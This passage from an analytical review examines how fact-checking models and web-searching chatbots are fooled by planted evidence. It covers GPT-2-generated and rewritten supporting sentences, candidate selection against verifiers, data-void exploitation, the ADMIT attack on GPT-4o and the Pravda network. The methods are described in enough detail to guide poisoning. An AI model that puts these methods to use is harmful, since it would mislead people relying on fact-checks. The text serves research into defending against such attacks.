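*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) includes an earlier edit of the same sentence for the same claim, in which a person changed only "Spanish-language" to "English-language". All the other information is preserved, so a moderator has only one error to find. The automatic version has more errors, but few readers would know the names of Comcast's subsidiaries well enough to notice them.

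In the Juventus example, rewriting the evidence took more than swapping a word. The false claim is that the Italian football club rejected its traditional black-and-white-striped home uniform in 1903. According to the original evidence, the club has worn those stripes since that year.

| Original words | New words | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| its kind | the football sections | Has no bearing on the claim |
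| has traditionally worn | and hasn't worn | Makes the sentence support the claim |
| kit | uniform | Replaces a word with the one in the claim |

The corrector expressed the idea of "rejected" by negating a verb already in the sentence, without using the word itself, so the attack does not depend on finding a word in the claim that fits into the evidence. Changing "kit" to "uniform" keeps the meaning but gives the sentence another word in common with the claim, which may help it to be retrieved. The contraction "hasn't", however, looks out of place in an encyclopaedia.

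Other rewrites are easier to spot. One false claim names Yoo Jae Suk as the host of the Korean show *Weekly Idol*. The original sentence names two hosts, so the corrector had to fill in two names, but the claim contained only one. For the other, it used "Kim Jong Un", the name of North Korea's leader. For the claim that Charles Manson has been proven innocent of all crimes, the new sentence describes him as innocent of the crimes "of which he was acquitted". This is nearly a tautology and supports much less than the claim asserts.

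### Effect on Refuted claims

In the main experiment, Abdelnabi and Fritz added up to two rewritten sentences per claim and left the originals in place. The table gives KGAT's accuracy on Refuted claims, the share of planted sentences that its retriever selected, and the share of changed verdicts that became NEI, all in per cent.

| Attack | Accuracy | Planted sentences retrieved | Changes to NEI |
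|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | – | – |
| Verifier version | 51.2 | 95.2 | 4.4 |
| Verifier version with candidate selection | 38.4 | 94.4 | 1.8 |
| Retriever version | 53.8 | 86.4 | 4.9 |
| Retriever version with candidate selection | 43.7 | 99.1 | 1.8 |

In the verifier version, candidate selection lowered accuracy by another 12.8 points without increasing the share of planted sentences retrieved. Almost all of these were already reaching KGAT's verifier. The simpler attack seems to have been less effective because the corrector's output often didn't support the claim well enough, which is unsurprising given examples like the one about Manson.

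Results for the retriever version support the same conclusion. With candidate selection, KGAT retrieved 99.1% of that version's sentences, more than for any other version, yet its accuracy was 5 points higher than under the verifier version. An attacker with only a retriever can still cause most of the drop in accuracy, though a verifier adds to it.

Very few of the changed verdicts became NEI, so nearly all became Supported, as the attacker wanted. For the most effective version, at least 31 in every 100 Refuted claims therefore went from the correct verdict to Supported. The attack success rate could be as high as about 62%, depending on what happened to the claims that KGAT got wrong before the attack.

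One planted sentence caused most of this effect, lowering accuracy to 44%. Abdelnabi and Fritz do not specify which version produced that figure, but it was presumably the verifier version with candidate selection, because without selection even two sentences lowered accuracy only to 51.2%. If so, the first sentence accounts for about 27 of the 33 points lost. Most of the damage from Du and colleagues' Grover articles also came from the first planted sentence.

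The attack also worked on three other verifiers without adjustment. Two of them use the large version of RoBERTa, a model related to BERT but trained longer and on more text. The table gives accuracy on Refuted claims in per cent. The paper does not label the figures for these three verifiers as using candidate selection, but they are close to KGAT's results with it, so the table uses those KGAT results for comparison.

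| Verifier | No attack | Verifier version | Retriever version |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGAT with BERT | 71.2 | 38.4 | 43.7 |
| CorefBERT | 72.8 | 36.9 | 43.1 |
| KGAT with RoBERTa | 74.7 | 44.9 | 48.8 |
| CorefRoBERTa | 77.5 | 42.1 | 47.6 |

The larger models were more accurate before and after the attack, but the verifier version still lowered their accuracy by 30 and 35 points. This shows that the attack transfers between language models. The results are weaker evidence about other designs, because all four verifiers use KGAT's graph network. Abdelnabi and Fritz did not test MLA, the system that had best resisted the Grover articles.

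### Keeping the original evidence

Abdelnabi and Fritz tested both add and replace access on the version of the verifier without candidate selection. Accuracy was 49.2% when the rewritten sentences replaced the originals and 51.2% when they appeared beside them, so keeping the genuine evidence raised accuracy by only 2 points.

In most cases, the verifier probably received the original sentences along with the altered ones. The attacker rewrote the two highest-ranked sentences, and adding the two rewrites could push the originals no lower than fourth place, still within the top five, unless text planted for other claims also outranked them. KGAT gives more weight to sentences whose words closely match the claim, and a rewritten sentence usually matches better than the original. That could explain why the originals had so little influence, though nobody measured the weights in this experiment.

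KGAT still labeled almost half of the claims Refuted after the refuting sentences were replaced. One reason is that some rewrites failed. Other sentences on the same pages may also have contained the same fact.

Another possible reason is that a model can often label FEVER's claims from their wording alone. In 2019, Schuster and colleagues trained a BERT model to label the claims without any evidence. It was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Annotators had often made claims false by adding a negative, so 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the training claims were in claims labeled Refuted. A verifier that has learned this pattern can answer Refuted without using the evidence, so it would appear to resist planted text, but only on claims that contain such a phrase.

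### Should a verdict follow the evidence?

These experiments count it as an error when a verifier changes its verdict to match altered evidence. One could reasonably object that a verifier is supposed to do this. Schuster and colleagues give the example of a claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had failed to win a Wimbledon title, which was true until she won one in July 2019. A fact-checker that reads her Wikipedia page should change its verdict once an editor adds the win.

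VitaminC tests whether a fact-checking model changes its verdict when the evidence changes. Schuster and colleagues collected about 200 million revisions to English Wikipedia and used a classifier to pick out roughly 305,000 edited sentences that seemed to change a fact. Annotators confirmed 107,056 of them and, where possible, wrote two claims for each edit, one supported only by the old sentence and one supported only by the new sentence. In one edit, the sales figure for Toyota's Prius cars rose from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, so the verdict on a claim that sales were below 5 million should change from Supported to Refuted.

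The team also measured how often a verifier changed its verdict on a FEVER claim when it received contrasting evidence. A model trained on FEVER did so in only 56% of cases. Adding VitaminC to its training raised this to 86%, and a larger model trained on both reached 91%.

A person who edits a refuting sentence to support a false FEVER claim is doing by hand what claim-aligned rewriting does automatically. In the VitaminC test, Schuster and colleagues count the changed verdict as a success, while Abdelnabi and Fritz compare the verdict with the claim's original label and count the change as a failure. A verifier that always followed its evidence would therefore get a perfect score on VitaminC and do very badly against an attacker who can replace the evidence.

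A verifier can also have the opposite problem and ignore its evidence. In a small trial, VitaminC tested the language model GPT-3 on the claim that fewer than 90,000 people live in Beaverton, Oregon. GPT-3 judged the claim false when the evidence gave a population of 91,757, and still judged it false when the evidence gave 86,205. A model that doesn't respond to changed evidence might resist a planted figure, but it would also miss a genuine update.

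The objection is therefore sound when the attacker has replaced the evidence, since the text of a sentence does not show whether an edit updated it or falsified it. Schuster and colleagues also trained a model to flag edits that change a fact, and its best F1 score, which accounts for both missed edits and false alarms, was 83 out of 100. Moderators could use such a tool to find edits to check, but it would flag an edit reporting Halep's real victory as well as one reporting an invented victory.

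The objection does not apply when the attacker only adds evidence, because the original sentence still contradicts the planted one. FEVER has no label for such a conflict. NEI is arguably the closest, since the evidence does not settle the claim, but fewer than 5% of the changed verdicts became NEI. Most of the results for claim-aligned rewriting, including the drop to 38.4%, come from this setting, so the objection applies only to the 49.2% result for replaced evidence.

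VitaminC cannot show how a verifier would handle such a conflict, because it pairs each claim with one version of a sentence at a time. Schuster and colleagues did not test whether training on it makes a verifier better at noticing small differences between two sentences or quicker to accept whichever sentence agrees with the claim. Researchers still use the dataset in the same way. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* takes 5,227 pairs from it in which a changed number reverses the correct verdict, and tests the model on the two versions in separate runs.

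## Generating new supporting sentences, and how this compares with rewriting

Claim-aligned rewriting starts from a sentence that contradicts the claim, and NEI claims have no such sentence. Abdelnabi and Fritz therefore built another planting attack, supporting generation, in which a language model reads only the claim and writes a new sentence supporting it. An attacker might also prefer this method for Refuted claims because it can produce many different sentences for one claim, while rewriting is limited to existing evidence.

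### From true claims to false ones

The model is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The original version continues whatever text it receives, so after a claim it would probably write the next sentence of an article, not evidence for the claim. Abdelnabi and Fritz fine-tuned it (trained it further) on Supported claims from FEVER, each followed by a real Wikipedia sentence that supports it. From these examples, the model could learn the style of Wikipedia's introductions and how evidence relates to a claim.

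As with rewriting, the model learns only from true claims, but it then generates sentences meant to support any claim it receives, including false or unverifiable ones.

In the simple version of the attack, the attacker plants whatever the model writes and needs neither a retriever nor a verifier. In the version with candidate selection, the attacker generates 160 sentences for a claim, scores each with their own BERT verifier, and plants the two with the highest probability of a Supported verdict. Abdelnabi and Fritz excluded exact copies of the claim and found that generating more candidates made the attack more effective.

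### Results for Refuted and NEI claims

The table gives KGAT's accuracy under attack, the share of planted sentences that its retriever selected, and the share of changed verdicts that became NEI, all in per cent. The original evidence stayed in the repository throughout.

| Attack | Refuted claims | NEI claims | Planted sentences retrieved | Changes to NEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 72.4 | – | – |
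| Supporting generation | 61.2 | 60.5 | 70.1 | 11.4 |
| With candidate selection | 42.0 | 32.2 | 85.7 | 3.8 |

Selection matters more for generating sentences than for rewriting them. On Refuted claims, selection increased the loss from 10 points to 29 for generated sentences, and increased KGAT's loss from 20 points to 33 for rewritten ones. A rewritten sentence starts with the right subject and needs only a few new words, whereas the generator has to write the whole sentence, and a single attempt often fails.

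With selection, the share of planted sentences that the retriever returned also rose by more than 15 points, even though the attacker's verifier doesn't score relevance. A sentence can hardly support a claim without mentioning the same people or things, so choosing the most supportive sentences tends to favour ones that the retriever ranks highly.

As in the Grover experiments, the loss was largest for NEI claims, at 40 points. But a wrong verdict on an NEI claim can be either Supported or Refuted, and Abdelnabi and Fritz don't say how many there were of each. Because the attacker chose sentences that supported the claims, most of the lost verdicts probably became Supported, though some may have become Refuted, which is not what the attacker wanted.

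The attack also worked on the three other verifiers. The table below compares its results with those of rewriting, in per cent. The generation figures for these three verifiers, like the rewriting figures, appear to include candidate selection.

| Verifier | Refuted, no attack | Refuted, generation | Refuted, rewriting | NEI, no attack | NEI, generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGAT with BERT | 71.2 | 42.0 | 38.4 | 72.4 | 32.2 |
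| CorefBERT | 72.8 | 39.7 | 36.9 | 72.8 | 34.5 |
| KGAT with RoBERTa | 74.7 | 43.2 | 44.9 | 68.8 | 25.6 |
| CorefRoBERTa | 77.5 | 45.2 | 42.1 | 70.0 | 30.0 |

On Refuted claims, rewriting did slightly more damage than generation to three of the four verifiers, while generation did slightly more to KGAT with RoBERTa. The two attacks differed by only 2 to 4 points, and both caused losses of about 30 points. On NEI claims, the two larger models had the lowest accuracy of the four. This may be because a verifier that is better at interpreting evidence is also more likely to detect that a planted sentence supports the claim.

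The attack also worked on reworded claims in Abdelnabi and Fritz's test, which covered only claims that KGAT had labelled the same way in both wordings before the attack. Accuracy under attack was 44.1% on Refuted claims as originally worded and 41.3% on the reworded ones. For NEI claims, it was 33.8% and 32.9%.

### Less training data, more damage

Cutting the training data to a tenth made supporting generation much more effective, but changed accuracy by at most about 3.5 points for the other attacks. With a generator trained on 10% of the data, KGAT's accuracy on Refuted and NEI claims together was 25.1%, 12 points below the average of the two results for the fully trained generator (37.1%). It was also below KGAT's 28.9% accuracy with the Grover articles.

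Abdelnabi and Fritz attribute this to the kind of sentence each generator writes. A generator trained on more data writes more varied sentences, closer to real Wikipedia evidence, which often mentions the relevant fact among several others. One trained on less data writes simpler sentences that support the claim more directly.

They also measured how far the evidence was from the claim using sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers, so that similar sentences are close together. The table shows the average distances alongside KGAT's accuracy on both kinds of claim combined.

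| Evidence | Average distance from the claim | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grover articles | 0.57 | 28.9 |
| Generator trained on 10% of the data | 0.75 | 25.1 |
| Generator trained on all the data | 0.79 | 37.1 |
| Genuine evidence | 0.87 | – |

Of the two generators, the one that wrote closer to the claim did more damage, which fits the explanation. But a 0.04 difference in distance seems small for a 12-point difference in accuracy, and Grover's text was much closer to the claims without doing the most damage. Distance also doesn't measure support, because a sentence can be very similar to a claim and still contradict it.

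Less training is another possible cause. Abdelnabi and Fritz trained the generator for 20 passes through its examples. If they also used 20 passes with the smaller set, that generator had only a tenth as many training steps, and the experiment can't separate the effect of less training from that of fewer examples. They also give no separate figures for Refuted and NEI claims, so the generator may have beaten Grover overall and still done worse on NEI claims, where Grover's articles were so effective.

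An attacker doesn't need much data. FEVER's training set has about 80,000 Supported claims, so a tenth of it would contain about 8,000.

It is less clear that simple, direct sentences would work best against a stronger verifier. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) tested fabricated evidence on newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5. On the hardest of three groups of false claims, GPT-5 was right 95.3% of the time without fabricated evidence and 99.0% of the time with a baseline version. Its accuracy dropped to 38.8% after one round of refining the evidence and to 24.6% after five. The test did not compare simple sentences with elaborate ones, but it shows that a newer model can resist one version of fabricated evidence and still be badly misled by a more carefully prepared one.

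### Tilda Swinton and Janet Leigh

Abdelnabi and Fritz illustrate the trade-off between effect and plausibility with the NEI claim that Tilda Swinton is a vegan. Grover's sentence repeats the claim word for word, which is the fullest support a sentence can give. When Du and colleagues appended exact copies of claims to articles, KGAT's accuracy on NEI claims fell almost to zero. GPT-2's sentence mentions her veganism only in passing, saying that she has earned recognition for her work "as a vegan and as a journalist". It supports the claim less directly but looks more like a line from a biography.

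Abdelnabi and Fritz consider sentences of this kind more plausible. They excluded Du and colleagues' appended paraphrases from their comparison because they thought it was unrealistic to attack with short restatements of a claim. By their distance measure, GPT-2's sentences are indeed closer to genuine evidence than Grover's are.

A human reader might disagree. GPT-2's sentence presents veganism as an occupation and Swinton, an actor, as a journalist, so anyone who knows her films has two reasons to doubt it. The bare claim contains only one doubtful statement, and short factual sentences are common on Wikipedia. Extra detail can make a sentence more like those around it, but it also gives an editor more to check.

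Claims that deny something cause a different problem, because the generator can drop the denial. For the false FEVER claim that the actress Janet Leigh was incapable of writing, it produced a sentence in which she studies art in London and becomes a teacher and writer. That sentence refutes the claim, so planting it would only strengthen the correct verdict.

Failures like this could be fairly common among Refuted claims, since FEVER's annotators often made a claim false by adding a negative. That may partly explain why generation did less damage to Refuted claims than to NEI ones, although the genuine refuting evidence must also have helped. Candidate selection should remove some of the failures, as long as at least one of the 160 sentences has the right meaning. Abdelnabi and Fritz did not count how many remained.

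Rewriting may handle denials better than generating new sentences. In the Juventus example, the original sentence stated the fact the claim denied, so the corrector only had to negate that sentence. The generator has no such sentence to work from. Still, one success and one failure are too few to establish a difference between the methods.

### The two methods side by side

The table compares the main version of rewriting with supporting generation. Accuracy figures are for KGAT with the original evidence still in place.

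| | Claim-aligned rewriting | Supporting generation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | The claim and two existing evidence sentences | The claim only |
| Fact-checking models the attacker needs | A retriever and a verifier | None, or a verifier for selection |
| Original information kept | Some | None |
| Planted sentences retrieved before selection | 95.2% | 70.1% |
| Planted sentences retrieved with selection | 94.4% | 85.7% |
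| Intended change of verdict | Refuted to Supported | Refuted or NEI to Supported |
| Accuracy on Refuted claims with selection | 38.4% | 42.0% |
| Accuracy on NEI claims with selection | Not tested | 32.2% |
| Candidates generated | 60 | 160 |
| Text planted per claim | Up to two sentences | Two sentences |

The main advantage of rewriting is that the retriever is likely to select the altered sentences. The attacker starts with sentences that a retriever has already ranked highly, and most of the rewritten versions rank highly too.

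This could account for nearly all of the difference between the two methods on Refuted claims. Suppose that the damage is proportional to the share of planted sentences retrieved. Rewriting with selection cost KGAT 32.8 points at a retrieval rate of 94.4%, so at generation's rate of 85.7% it would have cost

32.8 × 85.7 / 94.4 ≈ 29.8 points.

The actual loss under generation was 29.2 points. The calculation is rough, because generation's retrieval rate also covers NEI claims and the damage may not be proportional. But it suggests that a well-chosen new sentence, once retrieved, affects the verifier about as much as a rewritten one. Without selection, the same calculation predicts a loss of 14.7 points, but the actual loss was 10, so the generated sentences were also weaker evidence in that case.

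The comparison slightly favors generation, which had 160 candidates while rewriting had only 60. Rewriting might have done a little better with 160.

The advantage in context is harder to judge because it depends on access. An attacker with replace access swaps one sentence for a similar one, so the passage keeps most of its content. With add access, the original sentence stays, so the passage loses nothing whichever method the attacker uses. If the rewritten sentence goes on the same page, the page has two nearly identical sentences that disagree on one point, which could well attract more attention than an unrelated new sentence. All the results in the table come from add access. For replace access, Abdelnabi and Fritz give only the 49.2% for rewriting without selection. They give no figure for the most effective rewrites under replace access, where rewriting should be hardest to notice.

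Comparisons with the Grover articles are less fair because both methods planted two sentences per claim, while Du and colleagues planted ten whole articles. Abdelnabi and Fritz note this difference when they call Grover the strongest attack on NEI claims.

In Du and colleagues' test with one planted sentence, Grover still brought KGAT down to 19.5% on NEI claims, but the test limited only what the verifier read. The ten articles were apparently still in the repository, so the retriever could pick the best sentence from all of them. Supporting generation also produces a lot of text, but the attacker privately picks the best two sentences and discards the other 158 before planting anything. A fair test would put Grover's output through the same selection and plant two sentences from it.

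Grover also copied about a fifth of the claims outright, which Abdelnabi and Fritz did not allow their generator to do. The two studies started from different accuracies, too. On Refuted claims, generation seems slightly more effective than Grover, because it left KGAT with an accuracy of 42.0% rather than 42.4%. But measured from each study's own starting point, Grover lowered KGAT's accuracy slightly more, by 30.1 points compared with 29.2 for generation. Rewriting lowered it the most, by 32.8 points, though the margin is small.

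### What "subtle" can mean

Abdelnabi and Fritz expect rewriting to be stealthier than generating new text. Whether it is depends on what "stealthy" means, which could be at least three things: the original text survives, the planted sentence resembles the text around it, or an editor doesn't notice it.

Rewriting preserves more of the original text than generating a new sentence, which preserves none. But Abdelnabi and Fritz sorted their attacks only by whether they keep all, some or none of the information, and did not report how much survived in each sentence. The masker can hide close to half of a typical evidence sentence, so attacks that keep "some" of the information may not keep much.

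The nearest measurement of how closely a planted sentence resembles its surroundings is the distance between claims and evidence, which doesn't compare the sentence with the page around it. By this measure, GPT-2's sentences are more like genuine evidence than Grover's. Abdelnabi and Fritz give no distances for rewritten sentences.

Their examples suggest that rewritten sentences aren't always more believable than generated ones. For the false claim that Yoo Jae Suk hosts *Weekly Idol*, the rewritten sentence names the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un as his co-host. The generated sentence names Yoo as the only host and adds a list of production companies. The companies look invented or out of place to anyone who knows the show, but most readers would notice the error about Kim first.

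Nobody has tested whether editors are more likely to notice rewritten sentences or newly generated ones, though there is some related evidence. Liu and colleagues wrote in their 2025 survey that the ability of most attacks on fact-checkers to evade human detection "remains underexplored".

For each of 1,000 claims, Du and colleagues showed three workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, five pieces of evidence and asked which ones a machine had written. The workers caught only 23.6% of the Grover sentences, and 48.6% of the sentences they flagged came from Grover. In the main experiments, planted text made up roughly half or more of what the automated fact-checkers retrieved. If the share was similar here, the workers could have done as well by flagging sentences at random. However, they were asked to spot machine writing, not false statements, and they saw the sentences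 without the pages around them.

Small changes of wording can be hard to spot even for trained readers. In *MedFabric* (2026), three annotators with biomedical training read 120 pairs of answers to medical questions, alongside the relevant evidence, and tried to pick the fabricated answer in each pair. They scored 53.3 out of 100, where guessing would give about 50. This fits the idea that readers would miss a rewritten sentence, but the annotators were judging answers to questions, and the test did not include fully invented passages for comparison.

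The only evidence from Wikipedia itself concerns false statements that a person wrote. The philosopher P.D. Magnus inserted small errors into biographies of philosophers to see how quickly editors would correct them. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *48 hours on wikipedia* (2008), editors corrected between a third and a half within 48 hours and marked others as needing a citation. The median response time was 2 hours and 15 minutes, and about twice that for less prominent subjects. Magnus (2023) repeated the experiment in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* and found "surprisingly similar results".

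Editors catch many small falsehoods quickly but miss many others for at least two days. An editor who finds one bad change will often check what else the same user changed, so even a naturally worded falsehood can be found through its author's other edits.

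## Claims with little evidence: filling a data void

In both early studies of planted evidence, accuracy fell more on NEI claims than on Refuted ones. One likely reason is that the repository contained nothing to contradict the planted text. Outside a benchmark, a fact-checker faces the same problem whenever few reliable writers have covered a claim's subject.

Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term "data void" for such gaps. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) applies it to search terms that return little relevant material, none, or mostly bad material. One of its examples is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of about 500 people. A search for the name mostly returned pages that weather, property and directory websites generate automatically for every town in the country. Someone with an agenda could easily have got a new page into the top results,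 and few users would have looked further, since less than 3% of Bing searches led to a second page of results. A fact-checker whose verifier reads only five sentences uses even less than the first page of results.

### Five kinds of void

The following year, Golebiewski and boyd (2019) published an expanded version of the report that lists five kinds of data void.

| Kind | How the gap arises |
|---|---|
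| Breaking news | Many people suddenly search for a name or place before reporters have written much about it |
| Strategic new terms | Manipulators coin a phrase, publish material that uses it, and then bring the phrase to a wider public |
| Outdated terms | Writers stop using a term while people still search for it |
| Fragmented concepts | Manipulators separate related ideas into different vocabularies, so each search finds one political side's material |
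| Problematic queries | A disturbing phrase has long returned bad results, and nobody has published anything better |

Data voids around outdated terms and fragmented concepts are partly problems of vocabulary. Reliable text may exist under another name, and a retriever that compares meanings as well as words might find it. Breaking news is harder to handle because reliable text may not exist yet.

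A new term lets an attacker prepare the evidence in advance. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls that the people behind such terms wanted to surround each one with material, rather than bring visitors to a single website, so that anyone who looked it up would keep finding more. A fact-checker that searched for the term could then retrieve several planted documents that seem to confirm one another.

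The breaking-news example is the shooting at a Baptist church in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017. Hardly anyone had searched for the town before. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit had linked its name with Antifa, a loose movement of anti-fascist activists, in search results and in Bing's and Google's suggested searches. Newsweek then reported in a headline that far-right media blamed Antifa for the shooting. Search pages cut off the attribution, so users saw only the accusation. A fact-checker that picks out single sentences could lose an attribution in the same way.

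### Inserting text where there is nothing to rewrite

Rewriting and camouflaging both need an existing sentence to alter. A data void has none, so being able to overwrite documents is of little use there. Abdelnabi and Fritz say one reason an attacker might generate new sentences instead is to "pre-emptively fill the data void".

If the subject already has a page that omits the point in question, the attacker may only need to add one sentence to it. If the subject has no page, the attacker has to publish a whole document and get the retriever to find it, though few other documents would compete with it.

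### Two reasons for a verdict of NEI

A fact-checker can return NEI because its repository contains nothing relevant, as might happen with a claim about a village election that no newspaper covered. It can also return NEI when relevant text exists but doesn't settle the claim. For example, Wikipedia contains plenty of information about Tilda Swinton, but the FEVER claim that she is a vegan is labeled NEI.

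Most of FEVER's NEI claims are like the one about Swinton, because annotators made them by altering true statements from Wikipedia. The claim's subject therefore usually has a Wikipedia page, and the retriever usually finds genuine sentences about the subject.

This makes FEVER an imperfect substitute for real voids. It may understate the danger, because planted text in a real void competes with less genuine text for the verifier's five places, and the verifier's language model is less likely to have learned anything in training about an obscure village than about a famous actor. FEVER may also overstate the danger, because its repository contains only the introductions of Wikipedia pages. An NEI claim may therefore not be in a real void, since a fact-checker with access to the whole web might find the answer further down the page or on another website.

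FEVER is therefore better evidence of how a verifier treats an uncontested falsehood than of how easily a retriever finds one. Its repository is also a fixed copy from 2017, so it can't show what happens as a data void fills.

### Refuted and NEI claims with the same amount of planted text

Du and colleagues checked whether NEI claims lost more accuracy because the retriever found more planted text for them. They grouped claims by how many of the retrieved sentences came from Grover's articles, and the distribution was about the same for Refuted and NEI claims. Accuracy fell as the number of planted sentences rose, but NEI claims were far more sensitive to the increase. They conclude that even a little refuting evidence makes a fact-checker more robust, and they connect the weakness of NEI claims to data voids.

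If refuting evidence is what protects Refuted claims, removing it should narrow the gap in accuracy between Refuted and NEI claims. The repository that contained only planted articles provides a test. The table shows accuracy on Refuted claims minus accuracy on NEI claims, in percentage points, calculated from Du and colleagues' results.

| System | Clean evidence | Planted articles added | Planted articles only |
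|---|---|---|---|
| KGAT | 3.5 | 26.9 | 16.1 |
| CorefBERT | 2.0 | 22.1 | 11.8 |
| MLA | 5.6 | 40.0 | 1.4 |

Without genuine evidence, the gap almost disappeared for MLA and shrank by 40% to 46% for KGAT and CorefBERT. This supports the explanation for MLA, but something else must also have protected Refuted claims in the other two systems, perhaps their language models' built-in knowledge.

NEI verdicts may also be inherently easy to change. Du and colleagues appended sentences with altered names and dates, which didn't support the claims but still changed most of KGAT's correct NEI verdicts. KGAT may have learned to predict NEI when no sentence closely matches the claim, so that almost any close match changes the verdict. If so, a planted sentence wouldn't need to be very convincing, though the attacker would still want the verdict to change to Supported rather than Refuted.

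### Claims on which GPT-4o is undecided

A newer experiment groups claims by the fact-checker's own initial verdicts. In *ADMIT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that plants a few short passages beside genuine evidence. For one of the fact-checkers they attacked, which uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, they recorded verdicts on FEVER claims both without retrieved evidence and with clean evidence. They then planted five passages per claim and gave GPT-4o ten retrieved passages to read, so at least half were clean.

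| GPT-4o's verdicts before the attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Correct both without and with evidence | 52% |
| Supported in one case and Refuted in the other | 75% |
| NEI in both cases | 98% |
| Main set of claims, correct with evidence | 63% |

The attack almost always succeeded when GPT-4o could not reach a verdict from either its own knowledge or the evidence. It still succeeded on about half of the claims that GPT-4o had judged correctly both from its own knowledge and with the evidence, so having both gave only partial protection.

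The main set gives a hint of how much the model's own knowledge matters. GPT-4o was right about all of those claims when it had clean evidence, but Wu and colleagues didn't require it to be right without evidence. The attack's success rate was 11 points higher on this set than on claims that GPT-4o got right both with and without evidence. The main set has 100 claims, and Wu and colleagues don't give the sizes of the other groups. If the groups are similar in size, an 11-point difference could be due to chance, but the difference between 52% and 98% is much too large for that.

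Wu and colleagues describe the pattern as an association, since the groups may differ in other ways. The attack is also easier when GPT-4o starts at NEI, because it only has to move an undecided verdict to one side rather than reverse a correct verdict that the evidence supported.

The 98% group also differs from FEVER's NEI claims. Wu and colleagues ignored FEVER's labels when forming it, so it can include true or false claims whose evidence exists but that GPT-4o didn't receive or didn't recognise. To the verifier, this looks the same as a data void. An attacker may therefore benefit from a weak retriever even when the web has plenty of good evidence.

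### Planting before counter-evidence exists

Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, argue that a new false claim often has no counter-evidence yet. A fact-checker that relies on finding text that contradicts a claim then can't refute it. The right verdict on the available evidence is "not enough information" (NEI), even if somebody has just made the claim up.

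A claim can spread while fact-checkers wait for better evidence. But a quick check relies on early reporting, and Du and colleagues point out that this reporting may be part of the campaign behind the falsehood.

An invented case shows why an attacker would want to plant evidence early. Someone claims that a factory fire has released a toxic gas, and publishes an article to support the claim. In the first hour, when the most people are looking for information, the retriever finds only that article. With no evidence against the claim, the verifier may return Supported. A day later, the fire service has published measurements that show no gas. The verifier now receives contradictory evidence, so the planted article is less likely to succeed.

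The attacker in the Grover experiments had an unrealistic advantage because it knew the exact wording of the claim. This is more realistic when the attacker invents the claim, since people who repeat a new rumour are likely to reuse its names and phrases.

None of the FEVER experiments varied the time of planting, so the size of this early advantage is unknown.

### Chatbots and the Pravda network

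Evidence from live systems mostly concerns chatbots that search the web. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported on the Pravda network of about 150 websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), these sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. NewsGuard found that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. It suspected "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with falsehoods so that they end up in chatbots' training data or search results. Only the falsehoods in search results are planted evidence in the sense of the FEVER experiments.

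Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, doubted that explanation and ran their own test in April 2025. They asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims, repeating each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

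| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that major news outlets had debunked | 96 | 0 |
| Questions from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 (8.8%) |
| Niche claims that closely matched Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

The broad questions included whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. One of the niche questions was whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, a claim too obscure for major outlets to have debunked. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite Pravda sites when better sources are lacking, and that successful grooming would have led them to cite those sites for all kinds of question.

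The pattern fits a data void, but similar wording could also explain it. Alyukov and colleagues wrote the niche questions to match particular Pravda stories, so these questions had less coverage from reliable sources than the broad ones and were also worded more like the Pravda pages. A search engine might rank those pages higher because of the wording alone. Testing niche questions that matched no Pravda story, or well-covered ones that did, would have helped to separate the two effects.

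The void also explains the citations better than it explains the false answers. Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim cited a Pravda site. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 and never cited the network. Its answers to the same question differed in 17% of cases, compared with 3% to 4% for the other chatbots. That looks more like guessing than reliance on a planted page, although Gemini may have used other unreliable sources. Alyukov and colleagues can't rule out that chatbots invented answers, but they think this is unlikely to be the main cause, partly because they found no made-up web addresses and several chatbots made the same mistakes.

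This test is close to fact-checking, since the chatbots were asked whether specific claims were true and had to list their sources. But they were asked for a yes or a no, so they had no equivalent of NEI. The count of false answers also leaves out answers in which the false claim only raised doubt. About a third of the answers that cited a Pravda site without endorsing its claim presented the claim as one side of "conflicting reports". With three verdicts, some of those answers might have counted as a change from Refuted to NEI.

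A data void and deliberate planting can also occur together. Alyukov and colleagues think Pravda wasn't aiming at voids, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk regardless of Western media coverage. Others put more weight on intent. An analysis in Lawfare describes how false stories spread through fringe outlets until AI systems pick them up, and it attributes some of the resulting errors to deliberate attempts to corrupt those systems. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids. A retriever can't detect why someone published a page, so an untargeted flood of text may fill a void as effectively as a targeted article.

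### An invented hot-dog contest

In 2026, BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain deliberately filled a data void. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*, he says he published an article on his personal website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating the ranking as fact. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Google's data showed practically no search interest in the subject, which made it easy to dominate.

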